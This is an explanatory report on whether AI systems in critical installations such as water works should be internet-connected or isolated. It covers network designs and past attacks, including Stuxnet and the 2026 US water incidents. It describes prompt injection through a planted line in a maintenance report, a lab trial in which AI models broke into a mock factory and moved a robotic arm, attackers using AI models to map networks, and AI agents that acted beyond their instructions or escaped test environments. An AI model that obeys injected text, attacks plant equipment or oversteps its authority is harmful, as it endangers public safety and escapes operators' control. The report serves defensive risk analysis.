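# AI systems in critical installations: internet connection or isolation?

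## What is being compared?

Critical installations are sites such as power stations, water works and chemical plants, whose failure would endanger people or cut off essential services. The US government sorts them, along with hospitals, banks and telephone networks, into sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. Operators of critical installations have long used statistical models and machine learning (software that derives its rules from data). More recently, they have started using large language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose, and AI agents, which take actions through software tools. So far they use these newer systems mostly in their business operations.

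A connected AI system has a two-way network path, direct or through other machines, to the internet or to a provider. The provider is the company that supplies, hosts or updates the AI model. An isolated AI system runs on site and has no network path in or out at any time. Neither is clearly safer against every risk, because a connection gives attackers a way in but also lets the provider notice when a model has started to fail.

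In this comparison between connection and isolation, "safer" refers to physical safety and the continued supply of the service. In their joint guidance with seven partner bodies on AI in industrial plants, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, reserve "safety" for physical safety and "security" for the protection of information and computers. Security matters to the comparison because a break-in can lead to a poisoned reservoir or a citywide blackout.

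### Controllers, supervisory systems and protection systems

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how OT differs from office computing. Most of the differences arise because a fault in OT can affect physical equipment. An office worker can restart a frozen computer, but restarting a plant component often disturbs production, so engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead and test every software change first. Office equipment lasts three to five years and plant equipment ten to fifteen, sometimes more than twenty, so many plants run software that its makers no longer repair. Office security traditionally starts with keeping information confidential, whereas OT security puts safety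 first, then availability, then the integrity of data, and confidentiality last. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable, so isolation, as a security measure, has to be judged by its effect on safety.

A fictional regional water works can show how the parts fit together. It draws water from a river, filters it, and adds chlorine before pumping it to the surrounding towns. There must be enough chlorine to kill germs, but not so much that the water becomes unpleasant or, at high enough doses, harmful. A sensor measures the chlorine in the treated water and sends the reading to a controller, an industrial computer that directly operates a pump, valve, motor or breaker. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump to close the gap. Engineers call this a control loop. It repeats continuously, at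 intervals that range from milliseconds to minutes across industry.

Supervisory systems, one step above the controllers, gather readings from many of them, display the readings on operators' screens, raise alarms and pass down new set points. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains that these systems oversee the controllers that move the equipment but do not move it themselves. Loops can also nest, so that the output of a slower outer loop becomes the set point of a faster inner one. An AI dosing system fits into the outer loop. It forecasts how much chlorine the incoming water will use up and sends the controller a new set point, much as an operator would type one in.

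A protection system is separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the normal controls are doing. In its most formal version, it has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. Designers traditionally kept it physically apart from the rest of the control system so that a failure in one would not disable the other, though NIST notes that some modern products combine the two. Such systems are typical of refineries, chemical plants and nuclear sites. The water works has a simpler equivalent, a second chlorine sensor that cuts power to the dosing pump if the chlorine level rises too high and closes the outlet valve if it falls too low.

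For an essential service, shutting down is safe only for a while, a difficulty that a chemical plant may not have. Stopping the dosing pump prevents an overdose with little downside. Closing the outlet valve keeps underdosed water from reaching the towns, but it also stops the supply, and once the storage tanks run dry a hospital has no water.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort this equipment by its distance from the physical process. Level 0 is the machinery itself and Level 5 is the corporate network. The joint guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC lists established and potential uses of AI along this scale. The table gives examples from it, with the two business levels in one row because the agencies treat them together.

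| Level | What runs there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Readings that engineers use to train predictive models |
| 1: local control | Controllers | A small pre-trained model inside a controller that flags abnormal readings |
| 2: supervision of one process | Supervisory software and operators' screens | A model that detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
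| 3: supervision of the whole site | Archives of past readings, production management | A model that predicts when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computing | A language model or AI agent that improves office workflows; analysis of plant and office data together for signs of an intrusion |

Predictive models dominate Levels 0 to 3. Language models dominate Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that staff have exported from the plant. A small predictive model inside a controller can run without an outside connection. A large language model usually runs on its provider's servers, so it needs an outside connection unless the operator chooses an open-weight model, which can be downloaded and run on the operator's own machines.

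Internet connections can also appear at the lower levels, however. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to function, and they advise buyers to ask whether a product can work on the premises without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. An operator who doesn't ask may acquire a connected AI system at Level 1 by buying a new controller. Such a connection also conflicts with the usual rule for plant networks that equipment should communicate only with the level next to its own. NIST gives the example of a firewall (a device that filters network traffic) that prevents Level 4 machines from reaching Levels 2, 1 or 0 directly. An AI service outside the company that sends set points to a controller has to pass through or bypass every one of those boundaries.

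Formal standards do not yet cover such cases well. The agencies observe that current international AI standards suit office computing better than OT. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded guidance on AI for the next edition of its OT guide.

### Three degrees of authority

How much harm an AI system can do depends first on what it may do without human approval. CISA and ASD's ACSC distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. It helps to divide active systems further, which gives three degrees of autonomy.

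An advisory AI system displays a recommended chlorine dose, and an operator decides whether to enter it. A system that adjusts within limits enters the set point itself, but the controller rejects any value outside a band that engineers have fixed. A system that commands operates equipment or rewrites control logic with no such band and no person approving each step. The agencies urge caution with active systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they recommend limiting active control that has no human in the loop. They also say that operators should almost certainly not use language models to make safety decisions in a plant.

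The boundaries between these degrees can blur. Operators who have accepted many good recommendations may stop checking new ones, and then an advisory system in practice controls the plant. The agencies list this overreliance among the risks of AI. If the band that limits an AI system is a setting in its own software, a fault or an intruder in that software can widen it. The limit therefore protects the plant only if it is set somewhere the AI system cannot write to, such as the controller or the protection system.

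An AI system's authority over equipment is independent of whether it is connected to the internet. An isolated system may control every pump on the site, while a connected one may only draw graphs for the maintenance planner. Disconnecting a system changes who can reach it and what it can reach outside the site, but not its power over the equipment.

### Five degrees of connection

Between an open line and none at all there are several arrangements, and they run in this order from most exposed to least:

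1. With open internet access, the AI system can exchange data with any address, and outsiders may be able to reach it in turn. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners, points out that public search tools index internet-connected equipment, so that anyone can find an exposed industrial device.
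2. With a provider's cloud, the AI system exchanges data with one outside company, and firewalls block everyone else. The model often runs on that company's servers. The plant then relies on the provider's security as well as its own.
3. With a relayed connection, traffic stops in a buffer zone, a separate network segment where machines check it and pass it on. No outside computer communicates directly with plant equipment. Data still moves both ways, so the AI system still counts as connected.
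4. With a one-way link outward, hardware known as a data diode lets data leave the plant and lets nothing return. The provider can watch the plant and cannot send it anything over the link.
5. With isolation, no network path exists in either direction. Staff carry data out and updates in by hand.

A connection started from inside a plant can still bring data in. NCSC recommends that equipment inside the plant initiate every connection, because the plant then needs no open ports for incoming connections, which are a common target. But an ordinary connection also carries replies, and a reply can contain a new set point, a software update or an attacker's instructions. An AI system that its vendor says "only calls out" is therefore usually a connected system.

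### Blocked paths and missing paths

A network diagram may show the plant and the office as two unconnected boxes even though both run through the same machine. In a simple example from NIST, an engineer configures an eight-socket switch, the device that joins computers into a network, so that sockets 1 to 4 form one network and sockets 5 to 8 form another. Traffic on one network no longer reaches the other. This technique, called a virtual local area network (VLAN), is cheap and very common.

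All eight sockets still lead into one device, though, and a few lines of configuration divide them. An intruder who gains administrative access to the switch can delete those lines remotely, and an engineer can delete them by mistake. If there are two switches with no cable between them, someone has to enter the building and plug one in to connect them.

Physical separation means two networks share no active equipment. In its guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, ASD's ACSC (2026) rules out shared switches, routers, repeaters, multiplexers and computers, and says the less critical network should not control backup power. The agency rates VLANs and similar settings as only "minimally effective" at keeping vital systems separate, and accepts them as a stopgap until something stronger is in place. It judges newer systems that configure whole networks from central software the same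 way, and does not consider their assurance equivalent to that of physical separation.

A data diode enforces one-way data flow in hardware, so no change of settings can make it pass data backwards, whereas a firewall that blocks incoming traffic can admit it after a change of rules. The NCSC values diodes for this reason, but cautions that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data and does not check the content.

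Not every operator can achieve full separation. A water company with pumping stations scattered over a region may have to rent lines from a telephone carrier, and ASD's ACSC concedes that physical isolation may then be infeasible. It recommends that operators use dedicated fibres or wavelengths if they have them, and otherwise strong encryption on devices they control.

The word "isolation" can mean two things. ASD's ACSC uses it for the ability to disconnect vital systems and carry on working, which a connected site can have. A site has this ability if its staff have tested disconnecting it and kept the service running while the links were down. An isolated AI system has no links to disconnect. A plant that can disconnect in a crisis is still exposed through its links the rest of the time, and still benefits from them, so the two arrangements need different safety arguments.

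### Four routes to harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. For instance, the operator of the water works might argue that its dosing system is acceptably safe because the protection system stops the pump before an overdose can reach the towns. The operator would then have to produce tests that prove this.

Such an argument has to deal with four routes by which an AI system can lead to harm.

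An attacker may get in through the AI system's own connection, through the provider, or with a memory stick, and may then tamper with the model, its data or the equipment around it. Attackers can also use a method specific to AI, prompt injection, in which they place text in material the system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. For example, they could put such text in a maintenance report that a language model summarises.

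An AI agent can act beyond its instructions without any outsider being involved. Given a task and a set of tools, it may take steps that nobody authorised, such as changing a setting it was only supposed to read or using a network path its operators had forgotten. The risk table in the guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC, which the agencies describe as non-exhaustive, has no separate entry for this risk. In the closest passage, the agencies ask vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can "take inappropriate action".

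The AI can follow its instructions and still give a wrong answer because a sensor has failed, the training data left out a rare condition, or a language model has invented a plausible figure. Errors can also develop more slowly through drift, the loss of a model's accuracy as the plant or its inputs come to differ from the training data. New filters or a change in the river could cause drift.

A plant can lose its AI or the connection to it when a server fails, a cable breaks, or the provider withdraws the service. The danger depends on what the plant does next. CISA and ASD's ACSC want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and they warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

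An internet connection increases the risk from some of these routes and reduces it from others. It gives attackers more ways in, lets an errant AI agent reach more systems, and creates a link that can fail. It also lets the provider's engineers see and correct a model's errors and drift. Isolation reverses most of these effects, and the dispute is largely about how much each one matters.

### One water works, three designs

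The fictional water works uses an AI system because river water changes faster than a simple control loop can follow. After a storm, the water carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, and the ordinary controller reacts only once a downstream sensor detects the shortfall. The AI system reads the flow, temperature and cloudiness of the incoming water, forecasts how much chlorine it will need, and changes the set point early. The controller rejects any set point outside the band chosen by the engineers. If the AI system stops sending set points, the controller holds the last one until an operator takes over. The controller, the band and the protection system are identical in all three designs, so differences in safety come from the connection and its consequences.

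In the connected design, the model runs on the provider's servers. The plant sends readings and receives set points through a relay in a buffer zone. The provider's engineers monitor the model's performance daily and can replace it with a better version within hours. The relay makes the comparison fair, because isolation would look good next to a plant connected directly to the open internet, even if isolation had serious faults.

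In the design with a one-way link outward, the model runs on a server inside the plant, and a data diode sends the provider a copy of the readings and of every set point the model chooses. This system is neither connected nor isolated in the strict sense. The provider's engineers can see drift as it develops and phone the control room about it, but they cannot change anything themselves. Staff install new versions of the model from a removable drive, which they check first.

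In the isolated design, the same server runs the same model without the diode. The provider learns how the model performs only from records that staff carry out of the plant. Between those deliveries, the operators and engineers on site must detect a failing sensor or a drifting forecast themselves. As in the design with the diode, updates arrive on removable drives, only as fast as staff can check and install them.

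## How do attackers reach a plant through its network connections?

Of the three designs for the water works, only the connected one gives an outsider a two-way network path to the AI system. Operators have accepted such paths before because they could then monitor and run equipment from a distance, but the connections also gave attackers new ways in. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report from CSET at Georgetown University, treats this history as a guide to adopting AI. How much danger a connected AI system adds depends on the routes that attackers already use.

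### From the internet to the controllers

Attackers take two main routes into a plant. The shorter one is to connect directly to a controller that anyone on the internet can reach, often because a contractor fitted a cellular modem so that staff could check a pump remotely. The longer one starts in the office network, perhaps with a stolen password. From there the intruder looks for a machine that both the office and plant networks can reach, and uses it to get to the supervisory systems and, through them, the controllers.

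The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US agencies, describes attackers connecting directly to exposed and badly configured controllers at water, energy and local government sites. A group that the agencies link to Iran has been doing this since at least March 2026. The group copied the controllers' program files, altered or deleted parts of them, and falsified readings on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without any warning to staff. At one site, the group left the program's ordinary functions alone and overrode only the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

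The same method would work on part of the water works. The engineers' band protects the towns from a faulty or hijacked AI system, but an intruder who can reprogram the controller can also change the band. The second chlorine sensor would still cut power to the dosing pump, as long as its signal does not pass through that controller.

*The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter essay by Hammer that draws on official documents, describes a ransomware attack on an American gas company in February 2020. The ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, spread from the office network into the control network and encrypted the machines that displayed readings to the operators. It did not affect the controllers, and the company never lost control of the process. An attacker who crosses from the office network into the control network therefore does not necessarily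 gain command of the equipment, but can still prevent operators from seeing its readings.

### What a connected AI system adds

A connected AI system gives intruders another way into a plant. In the connected design, the firewalls let the provider's traffic through because the service needs it, so an intruder who takes over the service can send set points in the provider's name. As long as the controller keeps doses within its allowed range, the worst result is a dose at the edge of that range until someone notices. If the AI system can command equipment without limits, the intruder can send the equipment any command.

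The AI system also has to log in to the machines it works with, so it holds passwords or digital keys. A forecasting model that only reads an archive needs one account with limited access. An AI agent that looks up readings, files work orders and adjusts set points needs several accounts, including some that can control equipment. Anyone who takes over the agent can use all of them.

The plant data that AI tools use can also help attackers. Predictive models learn from years of readings, and a language model is most useful to maintenance staff when it can search manuals, diagrams and controller programs. Operators who adopt these tools tend to gather in one place what used to be spread over several archives and a few engineers' memories. Vinayak Godse, who heads the Data Security Council of India, argues that industrial attackers usually had a way in but lacked an engineer who understood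 what would happen to the process afterwards. A searchable store of plant documents supplies some of that understanding, and the Iranian-affiliated group's habit of copying program files before changing them suggests that attackers value such material. An isolated AI system may hold the same documents, but a thief would have to get them out of the building.

### Prompt injection

Against a language model, an attacker may not need to break into anything, because one planted sentence can be enough.

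Suppose the water works uses a language model to read maintenance reports and draft changes to the chlorine set point. An attacker inserts a line into a contractor's report requiring a lower chlorine target. A human reader would probably find this odd and phone the contractor. The model receives the operator's instructions and the report as one continuous text. Training makes it more likely to follow the operator than a line in a report, but it can tell the two apart only by learned judgement.

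Prompt injection has no complete fix. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers dealt with it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models don't allow this separation, because people use them to follow instructions written in ordinary prose. Developers can label documents as untrusted, train the model on known attacks, and place a filter in front of it. These measures make attacks succeed less often but don't rule them out, because attackers can reword a message endlessly and the filter is often another language model with the same weakness. Stricter designs limit what the model may do once it has read untrusted text, which gives firmer guarantees but removes some of the model's usefulness to the operator.

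An attack that rarely succeeds can also be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a message that fails once may fail every time. But an attacker who can see how the model responds will drop the messages that fail and improve the ones that nearly work, which can raise the chance of success above 63%.

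According to *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*, joint guidance by CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners lists prompt injection and the poisoning of training data among the risks of AI in industrial plants. The risk of prompt injection depends on the kind of model. The dosing model in the three designs reads only numbers, so an attacker cannot give it written instructions and would have to falsify its sensor readings. Isolation only partly protects a language model. A report containing malicious instructions works just as well when a contractor brings it in on a memory stick, but the attacker cannot see the model's response or have the model send data out over the network.

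### The attacks on water and power in 2026

In late July 2026, intruders disrupted controls at water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities. An operator in the town of Braham found one Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump had stopped, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that one town lost its whole treatment plant for a time and had water only because its water tower was full enough.

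The FBI found that the intruders had reached internet-facing controllers and changed their passwords and network addresses, so staff could not monitor or operate them. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by 30 July. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* later reported that 12 or more states were affected, and cited a CISA count of over 100 exposed systems that the attackers targeted.

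The attacks caused flooding and loss of water pressure, according to a joint alert from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Low pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated groundwater into the pipes, as ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* noted. In Georgia, a pressure drop led the Clayton County Water Authority to issue a boil-water advisory to its 300,000 customers, according to *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*, a summary by the security vendor Tenable. Still, nobody seems to have drunk contaminated water. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that officials in the affected Minnesota communities and those responsible for nine Michigan systems said their water had remained safe.

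In early August some intelligence officials suspected that Iran was behind the attacks, but the federal government had not confirmed this, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The method was simple. Many of the controllers connected directly to a cellular modem with no firewall or gateway in between, according to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026). The intruders exploited no conventional software flaw, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, an article on a study by the security firm Securin, so installing updates faster would not have kept them out. The use of default passwords is best documented in an earlier campaign, in which attackers took over at least 75 controllers of a single make between November 2023 and January 2024. Many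 of these controllers still had the factory password or none.

An attack also put a British gas-turbine power plant out of service for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, which does not name the plant or explain how the attackers got in. The case is therefore not evidence for or against connecting an AI system.

Nobody has publicly attributed the water attacks or the turbine attack to AI. In May 2026, the industrial security firm Dragos reported on a break-in at several Mexican government organisations in which the attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the organisations' networks. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route to the control systems, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them. According to Help Net Security's summary of the findings,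 the AI did not produce a new method of attack, but it reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed. According to ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems*, Dragos concluded that operators still need firewalls, separated networks, changed passwords and software updates, and that they also need to watch their plant networks for intruders who get past these defences.

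The year's public record includes attacks with physical effects and one attack that used AI, but no attack is known to have involved both. Whether AI can cause a physical effect therefore has to be studied in laboratory tests.

### The Booz Allen test

On 6 October 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, an American defence and technology contractor, published the results of a trial of AI models against real industrial equipment. The firm built a mock factory in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of office and plant devices, including controllers, a supervisory system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. It divided the network into office, intermediate and production zones, as a working factory would. The Greek trade outlet Infocom reports that the firm used two advanced models from leading providers and declined to name them. Staff told the models which parts of the network to work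 on and gave them general directions, but no source code or engineering documents.

The models achieved all eight objectives that Booz Allen had set. They got into the supervisory system, took over an operators' screen, and in the last test located the robotic arm and moved it. One model took just over 16 minutes to go from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone. That time comes from a single run and applies only if the attacker can breach the perimeter.

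An AI model noticed that a single supervisory gateway already had trusted connections to fourteen devices, including every controller the model had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could send those controllers commands and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this possibility, and no real operator was there to be fooled. An AI system that adjusts many controllers from one server would be in much the same position as that gateway, and just as attractive to an intruder.

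Some defences worked for a while. Firewalls, separation between zones and security software on individual machines slowed the models, blocked some actions or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first refused a command to stop, and on one run a local setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. The models often then tried another method. The local setting resembles a measure in the FBI's joint advisory, which tells owners of Rockwell controllers to turn the physical mode switch to "run", which blocks remote reprogramming. An intruder on the network cannot turn a physical switch, so a measure like this protects a connected plant as well as an isolated one.

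Human staff approved every break-in step and every action that could have a physical effect, which limits what the test can show about AI acting alone. These approvals are less reassuring about attackers who use AI, because they would approve such steps without hesitation. If the reviewers also caught the models' mistakes, however, the results would overstate the threat, because a careless or inexpert attacker would not catch them.

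Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. It sells AI products for cyber defence under the name Vellox (Help Net Security, *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure*, 2026), and in June 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI that covers critical infrastructure. The firm also chose the objectives, equipment and layout for the trial. It does call the findings preliminary, and accepts that the consequences in a real plant would depend on the plant's design, its mechanical safeguards and the attacker's access. The trial is good evidence that AI can carry out such an attack in a plausible factory, but until somebody independent repeats it, it tells us little about how often such an attack would succeed elsewhere.

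### Passwords, expertise and scale

A month earlier, Booz Allen had tested 18 American and Chinese models on an office-style network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee password. It was also the only model to succeed in a harder test without a password. Three other models took full control of the network, presumably with the password.

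This gap between starting with a password and starting without one matters for a plant that connects an AI system, because the system stores the kind of passwords that the weaker models needed. The gap may not last, since the article's headline refers to a further finding that inexpensive attack software could lift a low-ranked model enough to upset the whole ranking. Booz Allen launched a defensive product with this report and claimed that its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*.

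Industrial knowledge has also become easier to obtain. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, entered an AI agent in a 48-hour industrial security contest that Dragos ran in October 2025 for more than 1,000 teams. The agent solved 32 of the 34 challenges, led between the seventh and eighth hours, and finished sixth although the researchers stopped it after 24 hours. People fetched the challenges for it, submitted its answers and gave it occasional hints, and the researchers work for the company that develops it. The contest also mainly tested analysis, such as reading network traffic and taking malicious software apart, which defenders need to do as much as attackers. Even so, the result supports Godse's claim that specialist industrial knowledge no longer holds attackers back as it used to.

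How much this matters depends on the harm an attacker intends. The intruders in Minnesota needed almost no process knowledge, because locking operators out of a controller doesn't require knowing what the controller does. Overriding a plant's safe limits while everything else appears to run normally requires a good deal. If AI makes that knowledge easy to get, attackers could attempt such an attack at plants that were never worth an expert's time, such as small water works, which may have owed some of their safety to attackers' lack of interest.

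### Minutes to break in, months to recover

Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, argues in the trade magazine POWER that AI can now find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while operators of critical infrastructure take months to discover an intrusion and recover from it. He was responding to incidents in which AI agents got out of their developers' test environments and broke into outside companies. He wants operators to speed up every stage of software repair and, in the meantime, to rely on firewalls, separated networks and narrow permissions.

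The first half of the claim fits what little evidence there is. Booz Allen's 16 minutes is close to his figure, although it measures movement through a network the attacker has already entered. The firm's earlier threat report found that intruders in 2025 took an average of under 30 minutes to get from their first foothold to a position from which they could move into other systems. That average covers cyberattacks in general, and both numbers come from a company that sells faster defences.

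"Months to recover" doesn't describe the July attacks well. Clayton County restored its service within hours. CISA reported boil-water notices and sustained manual operation in its alert, so some utilities evidently kept water flowing under manual control for a while with their controllers out of action. But a utility can restore its service long before it has restored its systems, and a stolen password or an altered program may go unnoticed in the meantime. Simonovich also counts the time it takes to discover an intrusion, which can be very long. Hammer cites a 2024 US finding that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been inside US infrastructure networks for at least five years.

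The difference in speed matters most for plants that plan to disconnect in a crisis, as CISA's CI Fortify programme asks operators to prepare to do. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*, Duncan Greatwood, the head of a security company, objects that intruders often move through trusted connections or use stolen passwords long before the crisis response begins. He has products to sell, but the timing supports his objection. If an intruder can cross from the perimeter to the control zone in a quarter of an hour, an operator who learns of the attack the next morning will disconnect too late. Disconnecting can still stop the intruder from sending further commands and keep a spreading attack from reaching other plants. Defence against a fast attack on a single plant depends on what was already in place, such as the controller's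 band, a mode switch, the protection system or the absence of a link.

### Is the connection at fault, or the way it was made?

Hammer concludes from the American record that every confirmed cyber incident at a water plant, pipeline or power facility "came through an open door, not a broken wall". The open doors were shared passwords, factory defaults and remote logins left on. If he is right, these cases are evidence against careless connections but not against careful ones. The July attacks fit his description well. A controller on a bare modem has little in common with an AI system that exchanges data through a relay, and none of the three designs for the water works would have exposed its controller in that way.

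However, the record of confirmed incidents is weaker support for careful connections than it seems. Attackers prefer easy targets, and while hundreds of controllers are exposed, they have little reason to attack a relay. The record also omits undetected intruders, and Volt Typhoon's five years of undetected access suggest that there may be some. In the Booz Allen laboratory, the models reached every objective despite firewalls and separate zones. But they mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so even this test was of a network that was only partly secured.

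Operators may struggle to keep their connections secure. In their joint advisory of April 2026, the agencies told operators to take their controllers off the open internet, and they repeated the advice on 22 July, five days before the Minnesota attacks began. On 17 November, sixteen weeks after those attacks, Securin still found 791 controllers of one of the affected models online, according to TechRadar. Hammer notes that over 70% of the water systems the EPA inspected between September 2023 and May 2024 were breaking basic federal security rules. CISA advised even well-run utilities to check their outside connections, because attackers were reaching modems that vendors and integrators had installed. An operator who argues that only poorly secured connections are dangerous has to show that its own will stay secure for the ten or fifteen years that plant equipment lasts.

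The same doubt applies to isolation. A utility that loses track of its modems may also wrongly believe that it has none, and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached a site with no internet connection. CISA's July count of over 100 targeted systems also doesn't give a rate, because nobody has published how many similar systems were online and escaped attack, or how many connected plants with proper barriers the attackers tried and failed to enter. Without those numbers, an operator cannot tell from the attacks how much a well-made connection adds to the risk.

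How much damage an attacker can do depends on what the link connects to. In July, an attacker who got through the modem had direct access to the controller and could stop the pump. At the connected water works, an attacker who takes over the provider's service can choose any chlorine dose within the band. To do worse, the attacker has to get through the relay, reprogram the controller, and defeat a second sensor that neither the relay nor the controller can command.

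## How does isolation fail?

A plant that its staff call isolated may have an unrecorded link to the outside. Its network is then not "air-gapped", the term security engineers use for a network with no link to any other, so an attack through that link is little evidence of how well a real air gap protects. Even an air-gapped plant takes in drives, laptops, software and people, any of which can bring in malware.

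### Links that nobody recorded

On 25 January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between Microsoft database servers, got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The owner's corporate network had a firewall that blocked the port Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a leased data line that joined the network behind the firewall. The worm came down this line from the consultant's infected server, according to NRC's *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), a warning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reactor operators. Poulsen (2003), in *US warns nuke plants of worm threat*, traced the worm's path from the corporate network into the plant's operations network.

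The worm's traffic clogged the network. Operators lost the use of a panel that displays the plant's critical readings for nearly five hours, and of the plant's process computer for just over six. The reactor had been out of service since early 2002, an analogue backup of the panel kept working, and the worm did not affect the control and protection functions. The NRC requires operators to isolate safety-related systems or allow them only to send data, so the plant's strictest separation seems to have held even though a looser one failed.

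Davis-Besse relied on a firewall and was not air-gapped, but the same mistake could happen at a site that believes it has no outside links. In February 2002 the NRC had warned operators about outside connections that bypass protective measures. The owner's IT staff dealt with the warning and never told the plant's computer engineers, who were responsible for the line. Those engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had fixed the flaw six months before the worm arrived. Afterwards the company began documenting every external connection and put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks.

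Modems and radios are harder to find than a leased line because they need no cable out of the building. In their advice on mapping connections, CISA and ASD's ACSC list mobile, satellite, Wi-Fi and point-to-point radio links, as well as remote access that vendors keep for emergencies. They also warn about services that plant equipment uses from other networks, such as an internet clock or the corporate login server. A review of the firewall's rules will not reveal a modem, because its traffic bypasses the firewall. If a supplier fits a modem to a pump on the same network as the AI server at the isolated water works, the AI system is no longer isolated, even though nobody has changed it.

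### Laptops and USB sticks at Natanz

Stuxnet is the best-known malware to have crossed a real air gap. It infected Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no direct internet connection. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, concluded from the malware's code that the attackers infected contractors' equipment rather than trying to break through the plant's network defences. The contractors had weaker security than the plant and permission to plug in their equipment there.

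Industrial controllers have no screen or keyboard, so engineers program them from another computer, often a laptop. A laptop used at several sites connects them, though with a delay. The earliest known version of Stuxnet, from 2007 or earlier, needed someone to install it on such a computer or to open an infected configuration file from a USB stick. A later version spread by itself through local networks and USB sticks.

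Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) traced the later version to five Iranian organisations, most of them industrial automation firms, using the log of infected machines that the worm carried. At one firm, the first infection came only hours after the worm's file was created. That was too soon for someone to have delivered a USB stick, so the attackers probably reached the firm over the internet and needed a human carrier only for the last stage.

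Inside the plant, the early version took over the controllers of a system that protected the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to operators' screens and software alarms while it closed valves and let the gas pressure rise. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that it also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that separate pressure controllers would read any pressure as normal. The later version raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again.

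The Iranian engineers had little reason to suspect sabotage, because their centrifuges had never run reliably. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back two years, but he accepts that outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected and that other faults could explain the trouble at Natanz in 2009. An antivirus company found the worm in 2010, when it was already spreading around the world through contractors' laptops and company networks. It eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers.

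At the water works, the second chlorine sensor is independent of the controller only if technicians service the two from different laptops. Malware on a shared laptop could make the controller underdose the water and miscalibrate the second sensor so that it reads the low dose as normal. Keeping a separate laptop on site for the protection system would remove that path.

### Insiders

Most of the people who carried Stuxnet probably did not know it. Langner argues that the industry spent years worrying about malicious insiders and overlooked unwitting ones, who play a much larger part.

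The first infection at Natanz may have been deliberate. In 2019 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had brought in the malware on a USB stick around September 2007 (NL Times, *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program*, 2019). In 2024 the newspaper named a different man, the Dutch engineer Erik van Sabben (Dutch News, *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage*, 2024). One of its sources claimed that the malware was on a water pump he installed, though it is unclear whether he knew what he was doing, according to SecurityWeek.

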